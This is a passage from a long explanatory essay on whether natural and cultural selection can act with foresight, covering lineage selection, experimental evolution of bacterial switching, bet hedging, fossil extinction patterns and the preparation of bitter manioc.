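The trait that could have stopped the fungus declined because plants without it shared the benefit and left slightly more offspring. Suppose the same plants grow on a hundred islands that rarely exchange seeds. On ten islands every plant has the trait, and on the other ninety none does. The trait still reduces the number of offspring a plant leaves by as much as before, but the ten islands have no plants without it to outbreed the rest. When the fungus comes, it kills all the plants on the ninety unprotected islands. Seeds from the other ten gradually resettle them, and the trait ends up on all hundred.

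Each island's population is a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants that can persist, split or die out as a unit. Lineage selection occurs when some lineages die out or split more often than others. It follows the one-step rule, with islands in place of plants and the interval between epidemics in place of a generation. The trait's benefit arrives within that interval, so it no longer counts as late.

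### How often lineages have to die

The ten islands will not stay as they are. Sooner or later a mutation produces a plant without the trait, or a seed without it drifts in, and its descendants may take over the island. Whether the trait lasts depends on how often this happens compared with how often unprotected islands die out. Let *p* be the share of islands with the trait, *d* the chance per generation that an unprotected island dies out, and *u* the chance per generation that a protected island loses the trait. If a random surviving island resettles each empty one, then

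change in *p* per generation ≈ *d* *p*(1 − *p*) − *u* *p*

In each generation a fraction *d*(1 − *p*) of the islands becomes empty, and a share *p* of the new settlers carry the trait. This gain balances the loss when *p* = 1 − *u*/*d*. If *u* is larger than *d*, the trait disappears.

Suppose that the fungus reaches an island once in 200 generations on average, so *d* is 0.005. Each island has 10,000 plants, and one birth in a million produces a plant without the trait. That makes one such plant every hundred generations. With its 1% advantage it has about a 2% chance of taking over, so *u* is 0.0002 and 96% of the islands have the trait. If the islands were a hundred times larger, such a plant would appear in every generation, *u* would be four times *d*, and the trait would disappear. It would also disappear if the islands stayed small but the fungus came only once in 10,000 generations,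 or if a seed from an unprotected island took root every other generation. (The calculation treats takeovers as immediate. They would really last almost 2,000 generations, so the islands would stay protected for longer.)

The main reason to expect selection among lineages to be weak is that whole populations die out far less often than individuals are born. Ten thousand plants are born on an island in every generation, while the island's whole population dies out once in hundreds of generations.

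A trait is much easier to keep if it doesn't reduce a plant's reproduction. A plant without the trait then has no advantage, so its descendants have only a one in 10,000 chance of taking over an island of 10,000 plants. Since one such plant appears on an island every hundred generations, *u*, the chance per generation that the island loses the trait, is one in a million. Even if unprotected islands died out only once in 100,000 generations, 90% of the islands would still have the trait.

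### Bacteria that had to keep changing

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes an experiment in which lineages died often. It used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can take two forms in a tube of still broth. Cells of one form make large amounts of cellulose and build a mat on the surface, while cells of the other make none. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives the second form somewhere to live, and the second form uses up the oxygen in the broth, which makes living at the surface an advantage.

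Each lineage started with one form in one tube. After six days for mat-builders, or three for the other form, the researchers spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the opposite form. They used one such colony to start the next tube. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Because each tube started from one colony, a lineage could not carry both forms forward and had to produce the missing one by a new mutation every time.

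Barnett and colleagues ran four metapopulations, each with eight lineages that could replace one another. One metapopulation suffered a mass extinction at the 48th transition. In two others, the lineages that took over had a broken DNA repair gene, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other.

The fourth went through 80 transitions with its general mutation rate unchanged. The researchers traced 548 mutations in 84 genes. A lineage could change form in many ways, but some made it hard to change back. For example, a lineage that stopped making cellulose by destroying the machinery for it often couldn't start again. Mutations in one regulatory gene gradually became the usual way to change form and accounted for 306 of 520 transitions. In 186 of these, the cell had gained or lost copies of a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the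 gene.

Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters cause the rest to be misread and disable the gene. Losing the seven letters repairs the gene, and so does gaining another fourteen, because 21 is divisible by three. Such changes happen when the two strands of DNA separate during copying and rejoin one repeat out of place, which is more likely when there are more repeats. Strains with five extra copies had about 10,000 times the ancestral rate of these mutations in this gene. As lineages came to rely on the repeats, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per transition, which would raise a lineage's chance of surviving ten transitions from 5% to 35%.

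Before the repeats appeared, the gene had already acquired 24 mutations, each of which had changed the cell's form when a change was needed. Some of them weakened the gene's protein, and later ones compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as in the ancestor. Frequent reading makes DNA more likely to slip, so these later mutations also made the first duplication more likely, although they didn't spread for that reason.

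Even then, the switch was far from perfect. Every lineage that built up extra copies later went back to a single one, and extinctions continued. In a further experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, cut the population size 30-fold and gave them only 24 hours for each change. Most lineages made the first change by dropping the extra copy, and all of these failed to make the second. The lineages that had gained copies replaced them. After ten changes, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had sixteen.

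The switch also had a side benefit. During the six-day stage, 21% of changes through the repeats came with another mutation, compared with 6% of changes by other routes. Some of these extra mutations improved growth, and two of them together made the mat-building form about 40% fitter. Cells that change form early have more time to adapt to other features of the tube.

### How far this counts as foresight

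The Max Planck Society's press release for the experiment, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. Paul Rainey, the paper's senior author, is more careful in the release, referring to "what appears to be 'foresight'". In the paper, he and his co-authors call evolution by natural selection a blind process.

A cautious reading is better because the researchers decided that the two forms would alternate, that lineages that failed would go extinct, and that survivors would replace them. They call the regime "contrived" and say that such strict conditions are probably limited in nature. They also estimate that without replacement all four metapopulations would have died out early. At a failure rate of 26% per transition, an average of only 0.4 out of eight lineages would survive ten transitions without replacement.

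The evolved switch is a predictive model in the same sense as the protein reserves of the bacteria that prepare for their next nutrient. But it prepares only for changes that the lineage has met dozens of times. If the researchers had stopped the alternation, the cells would presumably have kept producing descendants of the wrong form at the same high rate. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit in simulated lineages. Their evolved bias towards useful mutations helped in environments they had met before, while a higher mutation rate helped in new ones.

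The experiment also avoids the problem that Williams raised, because the lineages did not have to accept a disadvantage now for a benefit later. Every mutation that changed a cell's form was immediately useful, and the routes differed mainly in how easily the next change could follow. This resembles the case of a trait with no disadvantage, which lineage selection can preserve even if lineages rarely die out. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point, noting that sceptics usually assume a mutation that improves evolvability has either no immediate benefit or a disadvantage, whereas the mutations in their experiment had an immediate benefit.

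The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve as a trait. The experiment does seem to show that this is possible, but it is weaker evidence of control, because only one metapopulation in four evolved the local switch. Two others survived by a cruder method that raises the rate of harmful mutations throughout the genome.

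Some pathogens face a similar regime in nature. *Haemophilus influenzae*, which can cause meningitis, has stretches of repeated DNA that frequently switch genes for its surface on and off. The host's immune system learns to recognise common forms and kills them, and a few cells that look different restart the population. Lineages die out often and survivors quickly replace them, so conditions are unusually good for lineage selection.

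### When competitors share a flask

Barnett's lineages grew in separate tubes, so a fast-growing lineage could not crowd out a slower one with better prospects. In the preprint *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead mixed over 300 natural strains of baker's yeast and let them compete in the same liquid. Each strain carried a DNA barcode that identified its descendants. Every two days they moved 1/250 of the mixture to fresh food. They ran 20 replicates in each of six growth conditions, and the longest runs lasted about 720 generations.

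The experiment gave any strains that were better at evolving hundreds of generations to overtake the others. In two of the six environments, however, a single strain took over all 20 replicates within the first five transfers, and the researchers ended these runs after 184 generations. In a third, one strain was the only finalist (a strain that made up at least 1% of a replicate at its last measurement) in every replicate. The remaining three environments each had three to five finalists across their replicates. Every finalist came from the top 5% in initial fitness for its environment.

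This result partly reflects how the researchers measured initial fitness. They inferred it from the first few transfers of the competition itself, or about 40 generations, so a strain that did badly then was already unlikely to survive to the end. Still, the early ranking mostly held over the remaining generations, though it could have changed. A strain that leaves 10% fewer copies per generation than the leader falls to less than a four-thousandth of its original abundance relative to the leader in 80 generations. To recover, it needs a very beneficial mutation soon, but it has fewer and fewer cells in which one could occur.

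The outcome was less predictable among the leading strains. In one environment, the ranking began to vary between replicates after 200 to 300 generations. One strain recovered from less than a thousandth of the population, apparently because of a single mutation with a large effect. So evolution during the experiment affected which strain won, but only among those that started near the top. The experiment had no recurring challenge that killed unprepared lineages. It therefore shows how short-term fitness can dominate when lineages share resources in steady conditions, but has little bearing on what happens when they live apart and conditions change.

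An earlier experiment shows that a lineage that starts out less fit can still win if the gap is small enough. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria that had been frozen at generation 500 of a long evolution experiment. They chose two clones carrying mutations that would later take over the population and two belonging to types that would die out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the losers, and if that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

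Woods and colleagues tested whether the winners had just been lucky by starting ten new populations from each of the four clones and letting them evolve for 883 generations. The winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average than the losers' descendants, although not in every pairing. The losers had a mutation that gave them an early advantage but meant that certain later mutations in a gene called *spoT* brought little or no benefit. Six of the 20 populations descended from the winners acquired *spoT* mutations, and none of the 20 descended from the losers did.

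The winners' early mutations were useful immediately and happened to leave the later *spoT* improvement available. The winners had not given anything up for its sake. As with the two bears in the changing climate, the difference in prospects was an accident of how the lineages were built. Unlike the bears, the winners started to benefit before the competition was over.

Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, worked out mathematically when selection among lineages should favour benefits that arrive later. In a large asexual population, many useful mutations are spreading at once, and a variant usually needs several more of them before it can take over. A variant that can gain better mutations later can therefore win despite a substantial immediate disadvantage. A fairly small increase in the benefit of those later mutations has the same effect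 as raising the rate at which they occur by several orders of magnitude.

But the theory covers only the additional mutations that a variant needs to take over the population. Nothing that happens afterwards affects whether the variant is favoured. A variant that rules out any further improvement can still be favoured if its immediate advantage is at least about 40% of the fitness gap between the average member of the population and the fittest. If it takes over, the population stops adapting.

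### Spreading the risk

Some benefits arrive later only because they appear in bad years. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and one type of organism multiplies by 3 in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, while a steadier type multiplies by 1.3 and 0.9. The first type has the higher average yearly multiplier, 1.6 against 1.1, but over two years it shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its starting number, while the steadier type grows to 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 times its own.

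| Time passed | Variable type | Steady type |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 year | 3,000 | 1,300 |
| 2 years | 600 | 1,170 |
| 10 years | 78 | 2,192 |
| 20 years | 6 | 4,807 |

A lineage's growth multiplies from year to year, so its long-run growth rate depends on the average of the logarithms of its yearly growth factors, not the average of the factors themselves. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so one terrible year can cancel several excellent ones. Accepting a lower average in exchange for less variation is called bet hedging.

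A plant can hedge against bad years by leaving some seeds dormant in the soil. Suppose that half of all years are good, and a seed that germinates leaves five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. Of the seeds that stay dormant, 80% survive each year. A plant whose seeds all germinated would disappear in the first bad year. If 80 of every 100 seeds germinate, the plant has 416 seeds after a good year and 16 after a bad one, so one good and one bad year multiply its numbers by 4.16 × 0.16, or about 0.67. If only 40 germinate, it has 248 seeds after a good year and 48 after a bad one, and the two years multiply its numbers by about 1.19.

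Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable tested this reasoning in 2014 on winter annual plants in the Sonoran Desert of North America. Their models accurately predicted which species would hedge more by leaving more seeds dormant. These were the species whose seeds survived well in the soil and whose seedlings had very variable success. Gremer, Kimball and Venable later studied 12 species in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* and separated bet hedging from predictive germination, in which seeds time their emergence for good conditions. A plant can use both strategies.

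Bet hedging can evolve without the reliable cue that predictive germination needs, provided bad years were common enough in the past. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025), an account of work by William Cuello and colleagues on these desert plants, reports that the best germination strategy depends on the pattern of rainfall. The fraction of seeds germinating each year that suited the old climate may therefore not suit a new one.

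A population can also prepare for rare events with very little loss of growth. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* gives the example of *E. coli*, in which about one cell in a million stops growing even while the rest multiply quickly. These "persister" cells can survive a dose of antibiotic that kills the others. If they slow the population's growth only by not dividing, the loss is about 0.1% over a thousand generations. Selection could therefore maintain persisters as protection against far rarer events than it could if they reduced growth by 1% every generation.

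Beaumont and colleagues (2009) watched a form of bet hedging evolve in the laboratory, an experiment described in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011). They moved 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* back and forth between still and shaken broth. At each move, they started the next round with a single colony that looked different from the type that had founded the previous one. By the ninth round, two of the lines had produced cells that switched at random between having a thick outer capsule and little or none.

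Nine mutations led to one of these switchers. The last was enough on its own to cause switching, because the original ancestor also switched when researchers gave it that mutation. But the mutation could spread only because earlier ones had left its immediate predecessor less fit than the ancestor. Once cells had the mutation, they switched without further changes in DNA. According to *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*, the switching depends on a chemical network in the cell that can settle into either of two states.

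Rainey and colleagues argue that excluding the common type favoured novelty, and that restarting from a single colony cancelled the disadvantage of producing misfits. They admit that the experiment doesn't prove this. Later simulations supported their argument by showing that switchers could spread from rarity even when switching lowered their fitness. In the simulations, it hardly mattered whether the new type suited its surroundings, because being different was enough to escape exclusion. The cells therefore needed no information about which environment was coming.

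Bet hedging may not require selection among lineages. As with the hardy annual plant, the ordinary one-step rule is enough if some of the steadier type survive until the first bad year.

### Whether noise makes selection far-sighted

*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post written under the mentorship of the researcher Richard Ngo, proposes that randomness can do some of the work of foresight. In a finite population, luck affects who reproduces, so selection reliably distinguishes two types only if their difference in fitness, *s*, is large enough compared with the effective population size, *N*:

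|*s*| × *N* ≥ 1

If a short-sighted type has only a small advantage, luck may keep a more prudent type in the population until its long-term advantage appears. Evolution would then seem to avoid a blind alley. The post calls this "hyperopic", or far-sighted, selection.

It gives the example of a tribe choosing between gardens and a heath. The gardens multiply the tribe by 10 in 99% of generations and wipe it out in the other 1%, whereas the heath always multiplies it by 1.1. In the long run only tribes on the heath survive. This illustrates bet hedging well, but noise in the formula's sense does not save the heath-dwellers, because the gardens' advantage is so large that selection would act on it in even the smallest population. Suppose the two types started in equal numbers in a valley with room for a billion people. There is a 90% chance that no disaster would hit the gardens in the first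 ten generations, and in that case the expected number of heath-dwellers left would be about 0.26. So the heath-dwellers survive only if the garden-dwellers cannot take their land.

The post also gives a more general condition. A trait that does the individual a small harm but brings a larger benefit later can succeed if the population is small enough that selection barely acts on the harm, but large enough that it acts on the benefit. For a harm of 0.1% and a benefit of 1%, the population would be between 100 and 1,000. The author calls this derivation very heuristic and expects dramatic cases to be uncommon in nature.

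We can check the first half of the argument with standard population genetics. In a population of 500, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 0.2% chance of taking over. A variant that reduces fitness by 0.1% has a chance of about 0.12%, but in a population of 10,000 the same variant's chance is about four in a trillion. Noise therefore gives traits that reduce fitness a much better chance than they would otherwise have, but never a better chance than a neutral trait has. Something else has to favour the prudent type, such as a benefit that reaches its bearers or the extinction of lineages that lack it.

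Small populations help lineage selection because a small island is less likely to lose a costly trait. But the same formula applies to lineages, and there are usually far fewer lineages than individuals. In Barnett's experiment, a lineage that failed 10% of transitions was about 22% more likely to survive each one than a lineage that failed 26%. Multiplying that advantage by the eight lineages gives about 1.7, only a little above the threshold. If the lineages had failed 10% and 15% of transitions, the result would have been about 0.5, and luck would probably have decided which one won.

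Ferrare and Good's theory also goes against the idea that selection favours later benefits because of noise. In their model, selection in larger populations more readily favours variants that sacrifice immediate fitness for later gains, because more mutations compete at once and a variant needs more of them to win. The post's argument concerns a slowly changing environment, while Ferrare and Good assume a constant one. But together the two arguments rule out any simple rule that noisier selection favours later benefits more.

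"Noise" can also mean variation among a parent's offspring, and selection can favour genes that increase it. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wanted* that there is a best amount. Most random changes do harm, but a population that lags behind a changing environment has more to gain from the few that help. When the environment changes steadily in one direction, the best amount should therefore rise with the speed of change. Selection should act against genes for more noise in moderately large populations, but favour them in poorly adapted populations above some critical size.

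Weinreich and colleagues think their approach answers the old objection that selection for evolvability would require foresight. A gene for more noise spreads because of the useful variants it has recently produced, and only while it stays attached to them. In bacteria that reproduce without sex, the attachment is permanent. In sexual organisms, recombination soon separates the gene from the variants it has caused, and laboratory strains with high mutation rates do not spread easily even in new environments.

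## Whether lineages become better at lasting over geological time

Barnett's bacteria became better at surviving, but only when researchers wiped out every lineage that failed. The fossil record shows how lineages have fared without an experimenter over hundreds of millions of years. If selection had gradually given lineages control over their distant future, a lineage that has lasted 50 million years should be harder to wipe out than one that arose 5 million years ago.

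### Van Valen's straight lines

In 1973, the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that a group's age makes almost no difference to its risk of extinction. He had collected the durations of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Several leading journals rejected his paper, so he founded a new one to publish it (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*).

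He plotted them as survivorship curves. To draw one, a researcher takes all the genera in some larger group, lines them up as if they had arisen at the same moment, and counts how many are left at each age. If every genus faces the same risk of extinction λ per million years, however old it is, the number left after *t* million years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(−λ*t*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. With a λ of 0.1, a thousand genera fall to 368 after 10 million years, 135 after 20 million and 50 after 30 million. Each interval removes the same fraction, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If older genera were safer, it would flatten out with age.

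Most of Van Valen's curves were close to straight. When he restated the result in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, he limited it to groups whose members live in similar ways, and noted that the constant extinction rate differs between groups. One group may lose its genera much faster than another, but within a group, an old genus is no safer than a young one.

Van Valen proposed that lineages can adapt for millions of years without becoming any safer because much of each species' environment consists of other species, which are also adapting. When prey become faster, for example, their predators evolve better eyesight or more speed. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

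The straight lines don't prove this explanation, since they would look the same if extinction were random and adaptation played no part. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) doubt that competition cancels progress so completely. They point out that species also help one another, which can make an ecosystem more productive and leave more for all of them, and they think the Red Queen applies only in a few unusual circumstances.

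### Older genera do survive better, but perhaps not because they improve

Many later researchers, working with more data, found that age does matter. *The Red Queen revisited* (Finnegan, Payne and Wang, 2008) analysed marine genera from roughly the last 540 million years and found that extinction risk fell with age in most intervals. Older genera tend to contain more species and live over a wider area, but these advantages did not fully explain the effect. The effect also appeared within most taxonomic orders, so it was not caused only by long-lived groups outlasting short-lived ones.

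This difference is weaker evidence that lineages become better at lasting than it first appears, because almost all of it was among the youngest genera. Beyond a certain age, genera became no safer as they got older. If lineages steadily accumulated resistance to extinction, older genera should have kept getting safer. Finnegan and colleagues also warn that uneven fossil sampling, or the way taxonomists define genera, could have produced some of the pattern.

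Even a real effect would not show that any lineage had improved. Suppose that half of a thousand new genera are fragile, with a 30% chance of dying out in each interval, and the other half are robust, with a 10% chance. The average risk starts at 20%. After five intervals, about 84 fragile and 295 robust genera remain, and the average risk is 14%. After ten, it is below 12%. The average falls because most of the fragile genera have died out, even though no genus has changed.

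In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (2026), Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues tested how much of the fossil pattern this sorting could explain. They used Jack Sepkoski's database of marine genera, which records the interval in which each genus appeared and disappeared. Their model gives each genus a random, fixed "toughness" when it arises. At each of 84 boundaries between intervals, it removes as many genera as disappeared in the fossil record, starting with the least tough. The model reproduced the advantage of older genera but exaggerated it, because a genus that had survived one crisis was certain to survive any milder one.

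Tikhonov and colleagues therefore added luck to the model by multiplying each genus's toughness at each boundary by a random factor, which typically raised or lowered it about 4.6-fold. The model then accounted for 64% of the variation in survival among genera of different ages, and bad luck caused 57% of the extinctions in the model. Finally, they let toughness rise or fall steadily as a genus aged. This barely improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate would change toughness by less than 11% in 100 million years. Individual lineages may still have become tougher, since gains in some could cancel losses in others, but the record as a whole shows no sign of a general improvement.

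Another explanation does let species become safer, but only by chance. In the neutral theory of biodiversity, similar species compete for limited resources, and chance determines which become more common. A new species starts with few members, so it can easily go extinct, but its risk falls if it happens to become common. James Saulsbury and colleagues found that this theory closely predicted how long species of fossil zooplankton lasted, according to the University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species* (2024). Johnson (2025) objects in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* that many theories can produce the same curve. His own model, in which species don't compete, can also make young species more vulnerable. Evidence from another group of plankton also challenges the neutral explanation. In *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the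 fossil record of marine plankton*, Trubovitz, Renaudie and colleagues (2023) compared 189 radiolarian species from the Southern Ocean and 101 from the tropical Pacific, and found that the more abundant ones did not last longer.

Age is sometimes a disadvantage. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that older insect lineages were at greater risk during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, but that age had no effect on extinctions in the stable periods before and after it. The researchers speculate that the older lineages were adapted to conditions before the crisis. If so, they resembled the simulated gene networks that fitted their past environments too closely and did worse in new ones.

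Fossil groups tend to spread, peak and then shrink, which looks like ageing and seems to contradict Van Valen's law of constant extinction risk. In *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017) argue that part of the law can be kept without contradiction if it describes when a group stops expanding instead of when it dies out. Competitors mostly determine the peak, while physical changes, such as shifts in climate, mostly cause the final extinction. A companion post, *Do species age?*, attributes the ageing to a species' surroundings, including its competitors, and not to the species itself.

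### Plants that reject their own pollen

The effects of sorting can accumulate only if new lineages inherit what allowed the old ones to survive. In Tikhonov's model, each new genus gets a random toughness, regardless of its ancestors' toughness, so later genera start out no tougher than earlier ones.

The nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes, is the best-known case of selection among species that do inherit such a trait. Many of its species are self-incompatible, meaning a plant rejects its own pollen and has to mate with another. Mutations often destroy this system, and the resulting plants benefit immediately because they can set seed with no partner nearby. Plants in this family have lost self-incompatibility many times and seem never to have regained it, so one might expect it to have vanished by now.

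In *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility*, Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues (2010) estimated speciation and extinction rates from the family tree of living species to explain why self-incompatibility survives. Species that could fertilise themselves split more often than self-incompatible ones, but their extinction rate was higher still. Self-incompatible species therefore had the higher net rate of diversification (speciation minus extinction). The balance works as it did on the islands with the fungus, so if the gap between the two net rates is twice the rate at which species lose self-incompatibility, half of all species will be self-incompatible in the long run.

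Goldberg later helped to expose a flaw in the statistical method. In *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) simulated traits that had no effect on diversification and placed them on real family trees. The method often found a significant effect anyway. One reason is that if something else speeds up speciation in one branch of a tree, a trait that happens to be common in that branch appears to be the cause.

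Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues studied the nightshades again in 2019, in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, and found that breeding system still mattered when their models allowed for an unobserved factor of this kind. That makes the overall result more credible than the 2010 analysis alone did. The separate estimate for extinction is less certain, because a tree of living species contains no direct record of the species that died out.

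Asexual lineages may show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Most asexual plants and animals, such as many dandelions and some whiptail lizards, have close sexual relatives, which suggests that they arose recently and that few asexual lineages last long. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that seem to have done without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years, are an exception. If asexual lineages do tend to go extinct early, this helps to explain why sex is so common despite its immediate disadvantages. But most asexual lineages would also be young if new ones kept arising and replacing old ones at random, so their youth alone does not prove that they are more prone to extinction.

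### Lasting without leaving copies

Some things seem to adapt without leaving copies of themselves. Pando, a single grove of quaking aspen, consists of thousands of genetically identical stems growing from one root system. New stems come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones. Stems in good soil last longer and send up more stems nearby, so over thousands of years the grove becomes denser where conditions suit it.

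*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) sets out three conditions for this kind of change. A thing's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough not to destroy earlier gains. Ordinary natural selection meets these conditions through reproduction, and Pando meets them by growing.

Arthur illustrates the power of such a process with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one attempt per second, guessing the whole combination would take about 10^25 years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, the search takes only about ten minutes, even solving one wheel at a time. It is this short because each correct letter is kept whether or not the others are right. If the lock held nothing in place until all 23 letters were right, the search would again take about 10^25 years. Persistence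 without copying is therefore no better than ordinary selection at assembling parts that are useless on their own.

Arthur distinguishes cumulative selection from a progressive sieve, a stack of finer and finer meshes through which only the smallest beads pass. The stack sorts existing beads without making new ones. Van Valen's example was weathering granite, which loses its feldspar and mica and leaves a beach of quartz. Tikhonov's model sorts fixed genera in much the same way, except that new genera keep arriving.

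Extinction has a little control over which kinds of lineages remain, since it can leave durable ones from many different starting mixtures. It cannot do so if the mixture contains none. It is also unreliable, because the traits that help lineages survive can change from one crisis to the next. Tikhonov and colleagues identified two fairly mild extinction events, about 282 and 245 million years ago, that removed unusually many very old genera, even though these had survived earlier crises.

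Arthur argues that selection can act cumulatively on the diversity of a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants), rather than only filtering clades, because diversity changes as species split and go extinct, and diverse clades probably last longer. If each species has an independent 50% chance of surviving a crisis, a clade of one species has a 50% chance of dying out, while a clade of ten has about a 0.1% chance. The advantage is smaller when one cause threatens all the species, as an asteroid might.

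Even so, the survival of a clade is a weak kind of success. Arthur notes that a clade remains the same clade by definition, however much its members change. Birds are surviving dinosaurs, but a sparrow has very little of what made an early dinosaur distinctive.

### Trends with and without a push

Life as a whole has nevertheless changed in ways that look directional. The largest and most complex organisms today are far larger and more complex than anything alive three billion years ago. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this required no tendency towards complexity. The first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be, so there was far more room to become more complex than simpler. He compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall and ends up farther from it only because he can't walk through it.

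Suppose many such walkers start at the wall and take one-metre steps, towards it or away from it with equal probability. Their average distance from it is about 8 metres after 100 steps and 80 metres after 10,000. This trend is passive because, without the wall, the walkers would spread out in both directions and their average position would stay the same. In a driven trend, the steps themselves are biased. If walkers without a wall take 51% of their steps in one direction, their average position moves only 2 metres in 100 steps but 200 metres in 10,000.

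In *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994), McShea proposed ways to tell driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, the minimum should usually rise along with the average, and descendants should exceed their ancestors more often than they fall short of them. In a passive trend, a group that began far from the lower limit should spread about equally in both directions.

Gould's account fits complexity fairly well, since bacteria are still extremely common and parasites often become simpler than their ancestors. Arthur also rejects the idea that cumulative selection must increase complexity, and notes that selection sometimes favours shorter genomes. Body size is harder for Gould's account to explain. *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (Heim et al., 2015) found that the average volume of marine animals had increased about 150-fold since the Cambrian, more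 than random spread from a small starting size could explain. Most of the increase came from classes of larger animals diversifying more than others, not from animals in general becoming larger. Differences among lineages can therefore drive a trend even if most individual lineages have no tendency to follow it.

A passive trend shows only that lineages had more room to vary in one direction, so it is no evidence that selection favoured the result. A driven trend shows that some bias lasted for a long time, which is closer to control, especially if lineages with different starting points move the same way. But the bias may come from immediate benefits at every step. It may also come from the surroundings, as the most relevant trend, a decline in extinction, suggests. *Decline in extinction rates* reports that extinction intensity has fallen over about the last 540 million years, roughly in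 inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

This could mean that later lineages are better at lasting, or that the Earth has become a safer place to live. In *Why the Early Paleozoic was intrinsically prone to marine extinction*, Pohl, Stockey and colleagues (2023) fed simulated ancient climates, continents and oxygen levels into a model of animal physiology. They attribute the high extinction rates of the earliest part of this period largely to the climate and the arrangement of the continents. This explanation does not require the animals to have been any worse at surviving.

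## Whether cultural selection can work without causal understanding

Unlike the genera in the fossil record, people can copy a neighbour whose crops or tools do better, so a useful practice can spread within a lifetime, without those who lack it having to die out. They may also copy a practice without being able to explain why it works, which makes the practice causally opaque. If causally opaque practices can protect people from harms that are years away, cultural selection may achieve some of what planners achieve with a causal model.

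### Copying the best, with mistakes

Suppose that everyone in a fishing village copies the trap that caught the most fish in the previous generation. Copies catch an average of 3 fewer fish a year than the original, with a standard deviation of 5. If there are ten learners, the best copy will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so it will catch about 4.7 more fish a year than the original (1.54 × 5 − 3). After ten generations the best trap catches about 47 more fish a year, even though most copies were worse than their originals and nobody knew which changes had helped.

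With only two learners, the better copy is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best trap gets slightly worse in each generation. Improvement therefore depends on how many people are copying and whether they can tell which trap is best, which is easy when a trap's value becomes clear within a few days.

Learners who can't tell what made someone successful may copy everything that person does. For example, villagers might copy their best trapper's drinking habits as well as his traps. *Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) cites mathematical models in which copying successful people, or following the majority, often works better than individual learning, which takes time and effort. Mesoudi adds that such copying sometimes spreads harmful behaviour.

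### The case of manioc

The best-known example of an opaque practice is the preparation of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root first domesticated in South America. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide when enzymes break them down. The plant stores the compounds and enzymes separately, according to *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia*, but crushing the root mixes them. A large dose of cyanide causes vomiting, dizziness and sometimes death. Smaller doses over a long period can damage the nervous system. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes konzo, a sudden and lasting paralysis of the legs that researchers have linked to a monotonous diet of bitter cassava. In parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo where konzo is common, even children without it show cognitive impairment.

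*Millipedes as Food for Humans* explains that Amazonian farmers grow bitter varieties of cassava because insects and rodents damage them less. The farmers make the roots edible by grinding, squeezing, fermenting and toasting them. Boiling alone, which a newcomer might try first, is not enough. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half the cyanide, probably because heat disables the enzymes before they can break down the cyanogenic glycosides.

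Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, made the example of manioc famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* uses his account to introduce causal opacity to students. Henrich drew on the anthropologist Darna Dufour's research among the Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon. Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide in manioc at each stage of preparation and found that it fell every time. The stages up to and including boiling remove the bitterness and most of the cyanide. The women then leave the mixture of fibre and starch for a few days, which removes most of the rest.

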